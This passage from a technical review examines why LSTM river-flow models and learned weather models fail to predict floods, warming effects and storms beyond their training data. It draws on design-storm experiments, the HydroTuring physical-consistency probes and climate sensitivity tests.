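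This is the same sum that gives the ceiling for a small river-flow network with tanh units, but over more cells. Anyone with the trained weights can compute it in one line of code, without running the model. This upper bound may be well above anything the network predicts, because reaching it would require every output gate to be fully open and every cell to be at its limit, with the sign that raises the prediction, on the same day.

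Kratzert and colleagues calculated the limit for one LSTM trained on 531 US catchments together and for 531 LSTMs trained on one catchment each. Over ten test years, only 10 daily flows in all the catchments exceeded the shared network's limit. More than 6,000 exceeded the limit of the network trained on their own catchment, an average of slightly more than one day per catchment per year. Many of the single-catchment networks therefore could not have predicted the annual peak of a fairly normal year.

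Kratzert and colleagues' explanation is that a shared network has to fit the high flows of the wettest rivers, which pushes its output weights up. Network size may also contribute. The single-catchment networks had between 8 and 32 cells, while the shared one had 256, so its limit is a sum of many more terms.

Single-catchment training was nevertheless the usual practice. Kratzert and colleagues surveyed 150 papers from 2021 to 2023 that trained LSTMs to predict river flow, and 122 of them used individual catchments. Hydrologists may have carried the habit over from conceptual models, which work best when calibrated to one catchment. The median accuracy of LSTMs kept improving as Kratzert and colleagues added catchments, up to 531. Groups of similar catchments gave better results than random groups of the same size, but no grouping was better on average than training on all 531.

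### Design storms on Swiss rivers

Engineers size culverts and dam spillways using a design storm, a rainfall total that statisticians estimate for a given return period. It may be larger than any on record at a site but still physically plausible. The Swiss weather service publishes such estimates for more than 300 stations, and Baste and colleagues found 25 catchments with a station inside the catchment or within 2.5 km of its boundary.

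The researchers trained five LSTMs, each with 64 cells, on ten years of data ending in September 2005. The training data included a flood that reached 183 mm a day in August 2005 on the Chli Schliere, a stream in central Switzerland. From a later five-year period, they picked 201 dates on which one of the 25 catchments had very heavy rain, between 34 and 139 mm. They replaced this rain with one-day, three-day and five-day design storms with return periods of 50, 100 and 300 years, spreading the rain of the longer storms evenly across the days. For comparison, they ran the same storms through a hybrid model in which an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV.

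The theoretical prediction limit of the five LSTMs averaged 73 mm a day. The highest flow they predicted was 60 mm a day, at the Magliaso-Ponte gauge in southern Switzerland, for a storm of 304 mm. Baste and colleagues then tried up to 1,000 mm of rain a day for five days. That total of 5,000 mm is more than Switzerland's wettest station has ever recorded in a year, but the prediction still did not exceed 60 mm a day.

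The shape of the response is as informative as the maximum. The table shows how much the rain and the predicted peaks grew between the 50-year and the 300-year one-day storm:

| Storms | Rain | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three with the highest runoff | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| The one with the highest runoff in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

In the first row, the LSTM's peak flow as a share of the rain falls by about a quarter (1.06/1.39 = 0.76). Hydrologists expect that share to rise, or at least hold steady, as more of the ground becomes saturated. Baste and colleagues accept that the share could occasionally fall in a real catchment, but they don't accept this as a sensible default.

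In catchments where little of the rain becomes runoff, the predicted flows stayed well below 60 mm a day and the flattening was much weaker. The LSTM often predicted more flow than the hybrid in these catchments.

The hybrid's highest prediction was 144 mm a day. Its predicted flow grew roughly in line with the rain, because HBV's stores release a fixed share of their contents, as the bucket model does. The LSTM inside the hybrid also levelled off in these storms, but this only kept HBV's parameters nearly constant. If runoff rises faster than rain in very large storms, the hybrid's predictions are too low too.

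Nobody has measured the floods these storms would cause, so the experiment cannot show which model predicted them more accurately. With the real rain on the same 201 dates, the LSTM was slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 1.08 mm a day compared with 1.22 for the hybrid. The case against the LSTM is that its response to much larger storms is physically implausible.

Baste and colleagues also point out two weaknesses in the storms. First, they changed only the rain, although a real record storm would have its own temperature, sunshine and snow conditions. They limited the mismatch by choosing days that were already very wet, but some of the LSTM's odd behaviour may still be a response to an unnatural combination of inputs. Second, the design storms are estimates for a single point, whereas the training data contained catchment averages. Rain at one station can be far heavier than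 the average around it, so a 300-year storm in this experiment is probably rarer than that for the catchment as a whole. Neither problem affects the theoretical prediction limit, which does not depend on the weather.

### Why the flow stops rising in a one-day storm

The obvious suspect is saturation of the cells. Baste and colleagues counted a cell as saturated when tanh(c) was at least 0.9 in size. The table gives the highest count among the five networks, out of 64 cells:

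| Gauge | One day, 50-year | One day, 300-year | Three days, 50-year | Three days, 300-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andermatt | 37 | 34 | 45 | 45 |
| Pollegio-Campagna | 32 | 32 | 51 | 50 |
| Magliaso-Ponte | 48 | 48 | 50 | 51 |

In the one-day storms, between a quarter and half of the cells were still not full, and neither a bigger storm nor 1,000 mm of rain in one day filled them. The three-day storms filled more cells, yet the LSTM's predictions for them were closer to the hybrid's. If full cells were the main problem, those predictions should have been further from the hybrid's.

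Part of the answer follows from the equations. The amount that enters a cell in one day is i × g, which is always less than 1 in magnitude, however hard it rains. An empty cell can therefore reach a state of at most 1 after one day, where tanh is 0.76. To count as saturated, it needs a state of about 1.47, where tanh is 0.90, and reaching that takes at least two days. This fits the jump between the one-day and three-day columns at two of the three gauges.

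The gates can make matters worse. When Baste and colleagues examined them, they found that most one-day design storms never reached the cell states. Either the input gate blocked the new information or the forget gate discarded most of the old. Both gates depend on the rain, and nothing in the equations ensures that heavier rain opens the input gate wider. Consider an invented cell in which i = σ(3 − 0.03R) and g = tanh(0.02R), where R is the day's rain in millimetres:

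| Rain (mm) | Input gate | New information | Amount added to the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Up to 50 mm, more rain adds more to this cell's state, as a hydrologist would want. Above 50 mm, the gate closes faster than the new information grows, so a 200 mm storm adds almost nothing. If the training data contained few days with more than 50 mm, this problem would barely affect the training error.

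A forget gate that closes in heavy rain is just as harmful, because it erases the effect of earlier wet weather when it matters most that the ground is already saturated.

The same mechanism may affect other LSTMs. Yang and colleagues mention saturated cells as one proposed reason why LSTMs underestimate extreme floods. But in their examples from small headwater streams, the flow predicted by an hourly LSTM also rose too slowly, which looks more like a limit on what can enter the cells than on what they can hold.

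### Bigger networks, more rivers and different gates

Kratzert and colleagues' results suggest training on more rivers, and a larger network has more output weights to add up. Baste and colleagues tried both, separately and together. In the table, flows are in millimetres a day, and the last column is the highest prediction in the design-storm tests:

| Cells | Training data | Largest flow in training | Theoretical limit | Highest prediction |
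|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Switzerland | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Switzerland | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Switzerland and US | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Switzerland and US | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Both changes helped, but the theoretical limit rose much more than the predictions did. The smallest network reached 82% of its limit and the best one only 57%. A high limit is therefore necessary for predicting great floods but says little about whether the network will do so. The response also still flattened as the storms grew. (The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the networks trained on both countries had fewer weather variables and catchment properties as inputs.)

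A larger network has a higher limit even before training, as Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025) note in *Relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM and network size*. With a common default, each output weight starts at a random value between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of cells. The absolute weights therefore add up to about √n/2, which is 4 for 64 cells and 8 for 256. Training changes this relationship because it adjusts the weights to fit the data. In the Swiss experiments, four times as many cells raised the limit by about two thirds instead of doubling it.

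Baste and colleagues also trained the network with a penalty on the largest squared error added to the usual average, to give more weight to the worst-predicted flood. The theoretical limit rose to 101 mm a day, but the highest predictions did not improve correspondingly, and the median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75.

Changing the activation functions did not help either. Replacing the final tanh with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that has no upper limit, made training unstable. Switching to the sLSTM, a newer design, lowered the median NSE to 0.78, the theoretical limit to 66 mm a day, and the highest predictions too. This happened even though the sLSTM's input and forget gates are exponential functions, which can grow without limit and so seemed likely to block less rain.

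The sLSTM's formulas show why exponential gates do not remove the ceiling. Large gates would soon make the cell states unmanageable, so the design divides each state by a running total of the gates:

c = f × c′ + i × g, n = f × n′ + i, h = o × c/n

The ratio c/n is a weighted average of all the past values of g. Each g is still the output of a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1, and so does the average. The output h has the same bounds as in an ordinary LSTM, and the theoretical limit follows from the same sum.

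### Floods that were in the training data

The LSTM fails even on some flows that were in its training data. The flow exceeded 73 mm a day on 66 of the training days, and the trained network cannot reproduce any of those flows, although training passed over the data 20 times. The architecture does not force this failure, because the output weights are free to grow during training, and larger weights would have raised the limit on the network's predictions.

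Baste and colleagues offer three explanations but say they cannot tell from their experiments which is right. One is that the 66 days are so rare, making up about 0.01% of the training data. Very large floods often involve a different process, in which water runs over the surface instead of seeping through the soil. Learning that process for so few days could worsen the predictions for ordinary days.

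Another is the use of squared error, which gives large misses a lot of weight but is minimised by predicting the average outcome for the given inputs. Suppose ten days look the same in the data, and the river ran at 40 mm on nine of them and 183 mm on the tenth. The prediction with the lowest squared error is about 54 mm, far too low for the flood. The measure that Baste and colleagues used also divides each catchment's errors by the variance of its flow, which reduces the weight of the rivers whose flow varies most.

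The third explanation, noisy data, makes such lookalike days more common, because the data may show unremarkable rain on a day of extreme flooding. An LSTM trained on such records would minimize its squared error by predicting less than the full flood.

Adding a penalty on the worst error mostly did not fix the underestimates, which is weak evidence that too little weight on floods was not the whole problem. The rarity of great storms and noise in the rainfall data together seem a more likely cause, with squared error turning the noise into underestimates. The larger networks predicted higher values, which suggests that 64 cells were also too few. More and better rainfall data for great storms would help with both rarity and noise, but such data are hard to get.

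### HydroTuring

The Swiss experiment tested one kind of change to the weather. In HydroTuring, Li and colleagues assembled 37 such experiments, which they call probes, and published results for 32 models in November 2026. Each probe generates artificial weather, usually for an invented catchment, runs the model, and checks the output against a physical rule:

| Law | Group | Probes | What they check |
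|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Closure | 4 | Water in equals water out plus storage: over ten years, within the snowpack, in each extreme storm, and across 12 different catchments |
| Mass | Invariance | 5 | Results do not depend on the time step, the catchment's area, the calendar year, the zero point for groundwater levels, or extra warm-up cycles |
| Mass | Response | 6 | Runoff responds sensibly to warmer or colder air, added or removed rain, snow falling as rain, an extra storm, wetter ground, and a storm up to ten times as large |
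| Mass | Dynamics | 5 | Flow does not react before a storm, declines without rain, settles under constant weather, and stays within bounds, and storage does not drift over 50 years |
| Mass | Groundwater and people | 4 | The budget accounts for aquifer recharge, exchange with outside groundwater, exchange between river and aquifer, and irrigation |
| Energy | Energy budget | 4 | Evaporation follows demand and available water, and heat balances at the surface, in the soil and in outgoing radiation |
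| Energy | Energy and water together | 3 | The heat used matches the water evaporated and the snow melted, and a drying surface passes its spare heat to the air and ground |
| Momentum | Routing | 2 | River channels hold a plausible amount of water, and larger catchments peak later |
| Momentum | Hydraulics | 4 | Water level rises with flow, friction balances slope, and flow and flood waves move at plausible speeds |

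A model passes a probe only if it meets every criterion in every randomly generated case. Li and colleagues checked the probes on 18 models that obey the relevant law exactly and 59 that they had deliberately broken. One of the broken models is a bucket whose outflow cannot exceed 25 mm a day, a crude copy of an LSTM with a low limit. The probe for extreme rain caught it in 6 of 10 random cases. The probe therefore uses three cases, which would catch it 97% of the time.

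The LSTM in the study is a released flood-forecasting network from the same line of models as Google's global flood forecasts. It reports only flow, so 26 of the probes did not apply. It passed 5 of the other 11 and failed 6:

| Change to the weather or catchment | What the LSTM predicted | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times | 35 of 526 mm of added rain (7%) ran off | Fail |
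| Same month given as hourly and as daily data | Runoff differed by 74% of the rain | Fail |
| No rain for two years | A near-constant flow of about 0.3 mm a day | Fail |
| Air 3 °C warmer or colder | The right direction, but too small a change | Fail |
| Snow falling as rain | Runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain | Fail |
| An extra 120 mm storm | Flow later dropped 0.18 mm a day below the run without the storm | Fail |
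| An extra storm, checked for earlier effects | No change before the storm | Pass |
| Constant weather for three years | A steady flow | Pass |
| Ten years of ordinary weather | Runoff of 34% of the rain, within the bounds | Pass |
| The same 60 mm storm on wetter ground | 16.4 mm more runoff | Pass |
| A catchment ten times as large | The same depth of runoff | Pass |

The first row agrees with the Swiss results. In the same test, an exact bucket model turned between 56% and 100% of the added rain into runoff. The invented catchment's soil holds at most 320 mm, so it could not have absorbed 526 mm.

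The other failures vary in importance. The network was at a disadvantage in the hourly test because it has no input for the length of the time step and so treats every hourly rain rate as a day's rain. Its response to warming fell slightly short of the required size in only three of five cases. A more serious failure is that it predicted a river would keep flowing at the same rate through two years without rain. Li and colleagues attribute this to a minimum flow that the network learned from its training catchments.

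These verdicts depend on the inputs as well as the network. The probes supply only rain, temperature and potential evaporation, so Li and colleagues estimated radiation and air pressure from those. They derived the catchment's properties from the artificial weather or set them to the training average. They acknowledge that a failure may reflect an unfamiliar catchment as much as a violation of physics. When they tested a hybrid model, a reasonable choice for one missing property changed two of its verdicts. The extreme-rain result is the easiest to trust, because Baste and colleagues found the same flattening in real Swiss catchments, using their measured properties.

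Process-based models passed 76% of the probes that applied to them, and AI-based models passed 74%. Li and colleagues conclude from this that a model's class does not predict whether it is physically consistent. But the 74% is weak evidence about LSTMs, because five of the seven AI-based models are snapshots of one mass-conserving network at different stages of training, and they account for 101 of the group's 133 results. The snapshots passed 77% of their probes, the one hybrid passed 71%, and the LSTM passed 45%.

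The process-based models varied widely. mHM did best, passing 21 of 22 probes. Among models with more than a handful of results, Raven did worst, passing 7 of 22. All 22 models that reported a ten-year water balance had an error of at most 2.5% of the rain, but some handled individual processes badly. HYPE stored 363 mm of water in soil that could hold 320 mm, and SHUD evaporated 27% more water than the weather allowed. The irrigation probe produced 22 of the 131 failures, mostly because the models did not account for the water withdrawn.

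A network built to conserve mass can still respond to storms in physically unrealistic ways. Every snapshot of the mass-conserving network balanced its water budget to within 0.001% of the rain, but each failed between two and six other probes. An early snapshot failed two and a much later one failed six, so longer training did not make the network more physically realistic. When Li and colleagues doubled a storm, the later snapshot's runoff rose by 17% more than the rain they had added. In four of the five snapshots, a storm produced hardly any more runoff on wetter ground than on drier ground, or even produced less.

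The hybrid, a differentiable version of HBV, passed the extreme-rain probe that the LSTM failed, as expected from the Swiss experiment, but it failed six others. In one, Li and colleagues made snow fall as rain. The hybrid's runoff changed by an amount equal to 35% of the rain, and even before the change it had produced 10,040 mm of runoff from 8,686 mm of rain. HBV's stores let the predicted flow keep rising with the storm, but they did not make the model reliable in other ways on an unfamiliar catchment.

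## River models in a warmer climate

A record storm pushes a model beyond its training data in a day, while a warming climate does so gradually, often through new combinations of inputs that are each still within their training range. Suppose a mid-April day that used to be 8 °C is now 12 °C. The river's training data include many days at 12 °C, but most of them were in May, when the sun is stronger, the snow has gone and the trees are in leaf.

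The resulting errors can be too small to matter in a flood warning. But water planners use projections of average flow to decide how much water a city or a hydropower plant can count on 50 years from now, and an error of 10% is serious for them.

### What warming should do to a river

Over many years, nearly all the rain and snow that falls on a catchment either evaporates or runs off:

average flow = average precipitation − average evaporation

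If the air warms and precipitation stays the same, evaporation should rise and river flow should fall. Evaporation here includes the water that plants take from the soil and release through their leaves. The percentage change in flow can be larger than the percentage change in evaporation. For example, if 600 mm of 900 mm of precipitation evaporates and the other 300 mm becomes flow, 5% more evaporation removes another 30 mm, which is 10% of the flow.

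Warming also changes the timing of river flow. More winter precipitation falls as rain, and the smaller snowpack melts earlier, so flow rises in winter and falls in late spring and summer. In rivers fed by glaciers, total flow does not fall until little of the glacier is left, because melting ice adds water.

The size of the fall depends on potential evapotranspiration (PET), the amount that would evaporate if the ground never ran short of water. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, compared two ways of estimating it. The Hamon formula uses only temperature and day length:

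PET = 1.2 × 29.8 × H × e / (T + 273.2)

Here H is the hours of daylight, T is the temperature in °C and e is the vapour pressure of saturated air, which rises steeply with temperature. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available to evaporate water:

PET = 1.1 × Δ/(Δ + γ) × R/λ

R is the net radiation at the surface, λ is the energy needed to evaporate the water, Δ is the slope of e against temperature, and γ is roughly constant. Temperature affects the estimate mainly through the fraction Δ/(Δ + γ), which cannot exceed 1. Warming from 15 to 19 °C raises the Hamon estimate by 27%, but raises the Priestley–Taylor estimate by only about 8% if net radiation stays the same.

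In today's climate, the two formulas give similar results because warm days tend to be sunny. Wi and Steinschneider cite several studies which found that temperature-based formulas greatly overestimate the drying effect of future warming.

A network can make the same mistake. Across 531 US catchments, the median correlation between daily temperature and sunlight is 0.85. A network that attributes evaporation to temperature alone may therefore fit the training data about as well as one that separates the two effects. Their predictions differ clearly only when temperature rises and sunlight does not.

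### Warming tests in California and the Great Lakes

In their first warming experiment, published in 2022, Wi and Steinschneider trained an LSTM on 15 catchments that drain into California's Central Valley and calibrated three process-based models (the Sacramento model, HYMOD and VIC) on the same rivers. They then added 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C to ten years of recorded temperatures and left precipitation unchanged. With the recorded temperatures, the LSTM was the most accurate model, with a mean NSE of 0.86 compared with 0.79 for the Sacramento model, the next best.

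All three process-based models predicted that total flow would fall in every catchment as the air warmed. The LSTM correctly predicted the seasonal shift, with more flow in winter and less in summer, but it predicted that total flow would rise with warming in six of the 15 catchments. On the Feather River, the process-based models predicted a loss of between 16 and 26 mm of annual flow per degree of warming, while the LSTM predicted a small gain.

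Warming might in principle increase total flow, as the LSTM predicted, since earlier runoff leaves less water in the catchment to evaporate in summer. Wi and Steinschneider thought this very unlikely, because several studies of US records link higher temperatures to less runoff from the same precipitation.

A test on past warm years did not reveal the problem. The LSTM still had a mean NSE of 0.79 when retrained on the 15 coldest years and tested on the ten warmest.

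They also tried adding physics to the LSTM. One version was trained to predict a process-based model's evaporation as well as the river flow. It reproduced the evaporation almost perfectly and predicted more of it in warmer air, but this did not correct the flow predictions. The network was not required to balance evaporation and flow against the same supply of water. Another version received the evaporation as an input. With evaporation from the Sacramento model, the LSTM no longer predicted rising flow in any of the 15 catchments. With evaporation from HYMOD or VIC, it predicted rising flow in more catchments than before. The Sacramento model's evaporation had the seasonal pattern closest to satellite estimates, so whether this remedy works probably depends on how well the process-based model represents evaporation.

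The direction of change is a lenient test, so in 2024 Wi and Steinschneider examined its size in 212 catchments around the Great Lakes. They trained each model twice, once with PET from each formula as an input. They then raised temperatures by 4 °C and recalculated PET, leaving precipitation and incoming sunlight unchanged. A model that has learned how PET limits evaporation should predict a much smaller loss of water with the Priestley–Taylor formula than with the other.

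In three conceptual models (HBV, Sacramento and HYMOD), the predicted loss of flow depended on the formula used to estimate potential evapotranspiration (PET). The median loss was between 17% and 25% with the Hamon formula, but only 6% to 9% with Priestley–Taylor. The LSTM predicted a loss of 20% with Priestley–Taylor and about the same with Hamon. Although PET was one of its inputs, its predicted losses followed temperature rather than PET.

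The conceptual models pass this test partly because their equations use PET to set the evaporation, so the comparison cannot prove that a loss of 6% to 9% is correct. It still shows that the LSTM had not learned a relationship that hydrologists have good reason to expect.

A mass-conserving LSTM was also fairly insensitive to the choice of formula. Conserving water is not enough here, because the network can send any amount of it to the trash cell. Wi and Steinschneider added a rule that returns the excess to the river:

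flow = water released by the other cells + max(0, water in trash cell − PET)

If the network puts 5 mm in the trash cell on a day when PET is 3 mm, the other 2 mm goes back into the river. With this rule, the network's losses closely followed those of the conceptual models under both formulas. It also predicted present-day flow about as well as the other networks did.

With this rule, the projection is only as accurate as the PET estimate, and the network still predicted large losses when PET was calculated with the Hamon formula. The rule also assumes that water is lost only through evaporation. This is reasonable around the Great Lakes, but not where cities divert rivers or much of the water seeps into deep aquifers.

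### Trading space for time

There is a serious argument that a large enough network should not need such rules. A river in Michigan may become 4 °C warmer than in any year on record, but rivers further south are already that warm. If a network is trained on both, its training data already include the projected climate, so the projection is no longer an extrapolation. Hydrologists call this trading space for time, and a conceptual model calibrated on one river can't do it.

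Training on many rivers helped in some respects. Wi and Steinschneider tested a national LSTM trained on 531 US catchments. It predicted that total flow would rise with warming in only 27 of them (5%), while the Californian network predicted a rise in six of 15. Nine of the 27 had permanent snow or ice on more than 1% of their area, so a temporary rise may be realistic there. But some of the others were in southern California and Arizona, where snow has little or no influence.

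For 29 catchments in the Great Lakes basin, however, the national LSTM predicted a median loss of about 25% with 4 °C of warming. The regional LSTM had predicted 20%, which was already well above the conceptual models' 6% to 9%.

To find out why, Wi and Steinschneider compared every pair among the 531 catchments whose average precipitation differed by less than 1%. The middle column of the table shows how the warmer catchment in a pair differs from the cooler one when they are 4 °C apart. The last column shows the estimated effect of warming a single catchment by 4 °C.

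| | Catchment that is 4 °C warmer today | Same catchment after 4 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming sunlight | +9% | Unchanged by assumption |
| PET (Priestley–Taylor) | +20% | +9% to +14% |
| Average flow | −20% | −6% to −9% (conceptual models, Great Lakes) |

Warmer places in the US are usually sunnier, so more water evaporates there than their temperature alone would cause. The national LSTM's loss is much closer to the middle column. It seems to have predicted the effect of moving the river south rather than the effect of warming its air.

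A warm catchment today is therefore a good guide to a cool catchment's future only for processes that depend mainly on temperature. Snow is the best example, because temperature largely determines whether precipitation falls as snow and when it melts. Consistent with this, the seasonal shift predicted by the national LSTM was closer to the conceptual models' than those predicted by the regional networks. Evaporation also depends on sunlight, which varies with latitude, so a warm catchment at a different latitude is a poor guide to it.

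The comparison has other limits. A catchment that is warm today has today's level of carbon dioxide, which affects how much water plants release, and its vegetation has had a long time to adjust to the climate. A warm catchment without glaciers can't show how a colder one behaves during the decades when it loses its ice. The hottest catchments in the training data have no warmer counterparts.

The results of another test favoured the networks. Hydrologists trained one LSTM on 148 catchments in north-eastern North America and another on the same catchments plus 1,000 more, many of them further south. They then used both LSTMs and four conceptual models to project each of the 148 rivers' flow at the end of the century under 22 climate models. For each projection, they found the ten extra catchments whose present climate was most like the projected one, and compared their seasonal pattern of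 flow with the projected pattern. The LSTM trained on more catchments came closest on average, followed by the other LSTM and then the conceptual models, although the differences were modest.

The larger LSTM had an advantage because its training data included the ten comparison rivers. The smaller LSTM's training data did not, so its second place is better evidence. But both results depend on the disputed assumption that northern rivers will become like today's southern rivers.

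### Rivers that rise in a heatwave

Short spells of weather, as well as long-term warming, can expose a false link between temperature and flow. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models*, published in *Water Resources Research*, describes a method for finding such links by isolating the effect of a brief change in one input, such as temperature, and tracking the response of the simulated flow over the following days. Hydrologists call the resulting curve an impulse response function.

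The study covered 672 North American catchments where the LSTM predicted flow well. In more than 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow, even without rain. It also made water appear to move through the catchment faster. In snowy catchments, the LSTM often treated PET as a cause of snowmelt. Higher PET should remove water from a catchment, but PET tends to be high when the weather is warm enough to melt snow.

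*Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026) suggests several possible causes. Temperature and flow may rise and fall together with the seasons for unrelated reasons. Training on snowy and rainy rivers together may also lead a model to apply a rule that is right for melting snow to rivers that have none. If so, adding more kinds of river has drawbacks as well as benefits. The paper proposes training that takes account of the type of catchment, along with changes to the inputs and the model.

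These results seem to conflict with the Great Lakes experiment, in which warming reduced flow too much, but the two tests differ in duration. An LSTM that takes a year of weather as input can respond differently to a warm week than to a warm year. In HydroTuring's warming probe, another LSTM responded in the right direction but too weakly. The errors differ across these tests, so a planner could not correct them by subtracting a consistent bias.

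### Conceptual models also lose accuracy

Conceptual models can also fail when the climate changes. Hydrologists have tested them with the differential split-sample test, which Vít Klemeš proposed in 1986. The modeller calibrates on a period with one kind of climate, such as cold or wet years, and tests on a period with another. In most such studies, the models did worse in the contrasting period. One of the clearest failures came from a 2011 study of 273 Austrian catchments, in which the HBV model, calibrated on 1976–1981, overestimated median flows in 2001–2006 by 15% and high flows by 35%.

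In *Why does a conceptual hydrological model fail to correctly predict discharge changes*, Duethmann, Blöschl and Parajka (2020) calibrated a conceptual model on data from 1978–1982 for 156 Austrian catchments and ran it to 2013. Over those 35 years, the air warmed by about 1.6 °C and precipitation increased. Measured flow rose by 18 mm a year on average, while simulated flow rose by 118 mm. Based on the water balance, evaporation had increased by 139 mm a year, but in the model it increased by 52 mm.

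They then changed one part of the set-up at a time. The table shows how much each change reduced the gap between the simulated and measured trends, which was 95 mm a year at the start:

| Change | Reduction in the gap (mm a year) |
|---|---|
| Rainfall data from a fixed set of gauges | 39 |
| The same, corrected for rain and snow that gauges miss | 47 |
| PET adjusted for plant growth seen by satellite | 36 |
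| Calibration on 25 years instead of 5 | 5 or less |
| Annual flows or snow data added to the calibration | 5 or less |
| PET formula that includes sunlight and humidity | 5 or less |
| Corrected rainfall and plant growth together | 90 |

About half of the gap came from the rainfall data. The number of rain gauges had changed over the years, which made the increase in rainfall look larger than it was. A network trained on the same data could have made a similar error.

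Most of the rest was a real fault in the model, which could not represent changes in vegetation. Plants were growing more vigorously and for longer, partly because forest had replaced farmland in places, and this increased evaporation. More calibration data could not fix the fault, just as more points inside the training range did not help a ReLU network follow a parabola outside it. Satellite images cannot show future vegetation, so Duethmann and colleagues recommend models that simulate how vegetation responds to the climate.

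The choice of PET formula mattered greatly in the Great Lakes experiment but hardly at all in Austria, probably because sunlight in Austria increased along with temperature. When the two rise together, past warming cannot be used to test whether a model separates their effects.

Few studies directly compare process-based and data-driven models, and their results do not clearly favour either type. *Robustness of Process-Based versus Data-Driven Modeling in Changing Climatic Conditions* reports a differential split-sample test on 161 European catchments. A physically based land-surface model, a conceptual model and an LSTM all lost accuracy, and the loss generally grew as the climate differed more from that of the calibration period.

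In a more recent test, hydrologists trained three kinds of model on 1960–1990 and evaluated them on the warmer years 2000–2023:

| Model | Median NSE | Change in NSE in the warmer period |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.74 to 0.79 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Hybrid | 0.68 to 0.71 | −0.03 to 0 |
| HBV | 0.53 to 0.56 | −0.03 to −0.02 |

The LSTM lost slightly more accuracy than the others, but it was much more accurate to begin with. Judged by the NSE, it remains the better choice for the amount of warming that has already happened. However, the NSE is a poor guide to slow changes in total flow because day-to-day variation dominates it.

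### Judging a projection without future data

Hydrologists can't check a projection for 2090 against measurements, so they rely on indirect evidence. Duethmann and colleagues regard the differential split-sample test as a minimum requirement. A model that fails on past changes is unlikely to work for larger ones, but passing is only weak evidence that it will, because future warming will probably exceed anything in the record.

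Sensitivity tests such as Wi and Steinschneider's can use conditions beyond those in the record, but like the Swiss design storms, they can create combinations of weather that may never occur. Adding 4 °C without changing humidity, wind or sunlight breaks the usual links between temperature and the other variables, and Wi and Steinschneider accept that this alone could make a network's predictions worse. A network that fails the test might still predict reasonably well in the future, when the inputs will change together.

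They suggest using weather from climate models instead, since it keeps the physical links between variables. The study of 148 north-eastern catchments did this, although its LSTMs used only temperature, rain and snow. Its LSTMs and conceptual models projected similar changes in annual flow but different seasonal changes, with the LSTMs predicting much larger falls in autumn. The agreement on annual flow is reassuring only if the models do not share an error. The Austrian case shows that models can share one, and none of these conceptual models simulates changing vegetation either.

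A model's response to rain is easier to check, because rainfall varies widely from year to year. Hydrologists measure this response by elasticity, the percentage change in annual flow for a 1% change in precipitation. In the same 148 catchments, the two LSTMs had median elasticities of 1.51 and 1.55, while the three best conceptual models had values between 1.65 and 1.77. In an earlier analysis of measured flows, three quarters of the 20 catchments it covered in the region had elasticities below 1.5. The LSTMs' response to rain was therefore more realistic, though estimates of elasticity vary with the method.

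Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, proposes a more detailed version of this check for all kinds of river model. The method compares impulse response functions extracted from the measured and simulated flow. Because these functions can vary with rainfall intensity and ground wetness, the comparison can expose faults that don't show in an overall score. Unlike the Great Lakes experiment, it needs no other model as a reference. Every storm on record adds evidence about the response to rain, but the record contains no comparable evidence about the response to a lasting rise of 4 °C under unchanged sunlight.

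## AI weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Forecasters can check a weather forecast within days, rather than the decades needed to check a projection for 2090, so there is more direct evidence on how learned models handle unprecedented weather. That evidence has changed quickly since weather services began running such models routinely in 2025.

### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A global weather model starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, x(t), which lists quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure at points on a grid. It then applies the same rule, M, again and again:

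x(t + Δt) = M(x(t))

In a numerical model, M comes from the physical equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. One approximate consequence of these equations is gradient-wind balance. Around a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon), it links the wind speed V to the slope of a surface of equal pressure:

g × slope = V²/r + fV

Here g is gravitational acceleration, r is the distance from the storm's centre, and f depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. With f = 0.00005 per second, a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre requires a slope of 5.4 metres per kilometre. A wind of 70 metres per second requires a slope of 10.3 metres per kilometre, which can be calculated without data from a storm that strong.

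A learned weather model uses a neural network fitted to past weather, usually to ERA5. ERA5 is a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which reconstructs past weather by combining a physical model with observations. FourCastNet, an early learned model, takes six-hour steps, so a five-day forecast applies the network 20 times. Learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than numerical ones. However, their forecasts of a storm stronger than any in ERA5 depend on their inductive bias.

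### A network that had never seen a strong tropical storm

A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans artificially by deleting strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. They measured strength by the lowest air pressure at sea level, since stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. In ERA5, 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 on the five-point hurricane scale, and 970 hPa to Category 5. They made five training sets from the global weather of 1979–2015:

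| Training set | Samples left out |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| noTC | All with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25% of the total) |
| Rand | As many as noTC, but chosen at random from those without strong tropical storms |
| noWP | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| noNA | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each training set, each from different random weights, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. They ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

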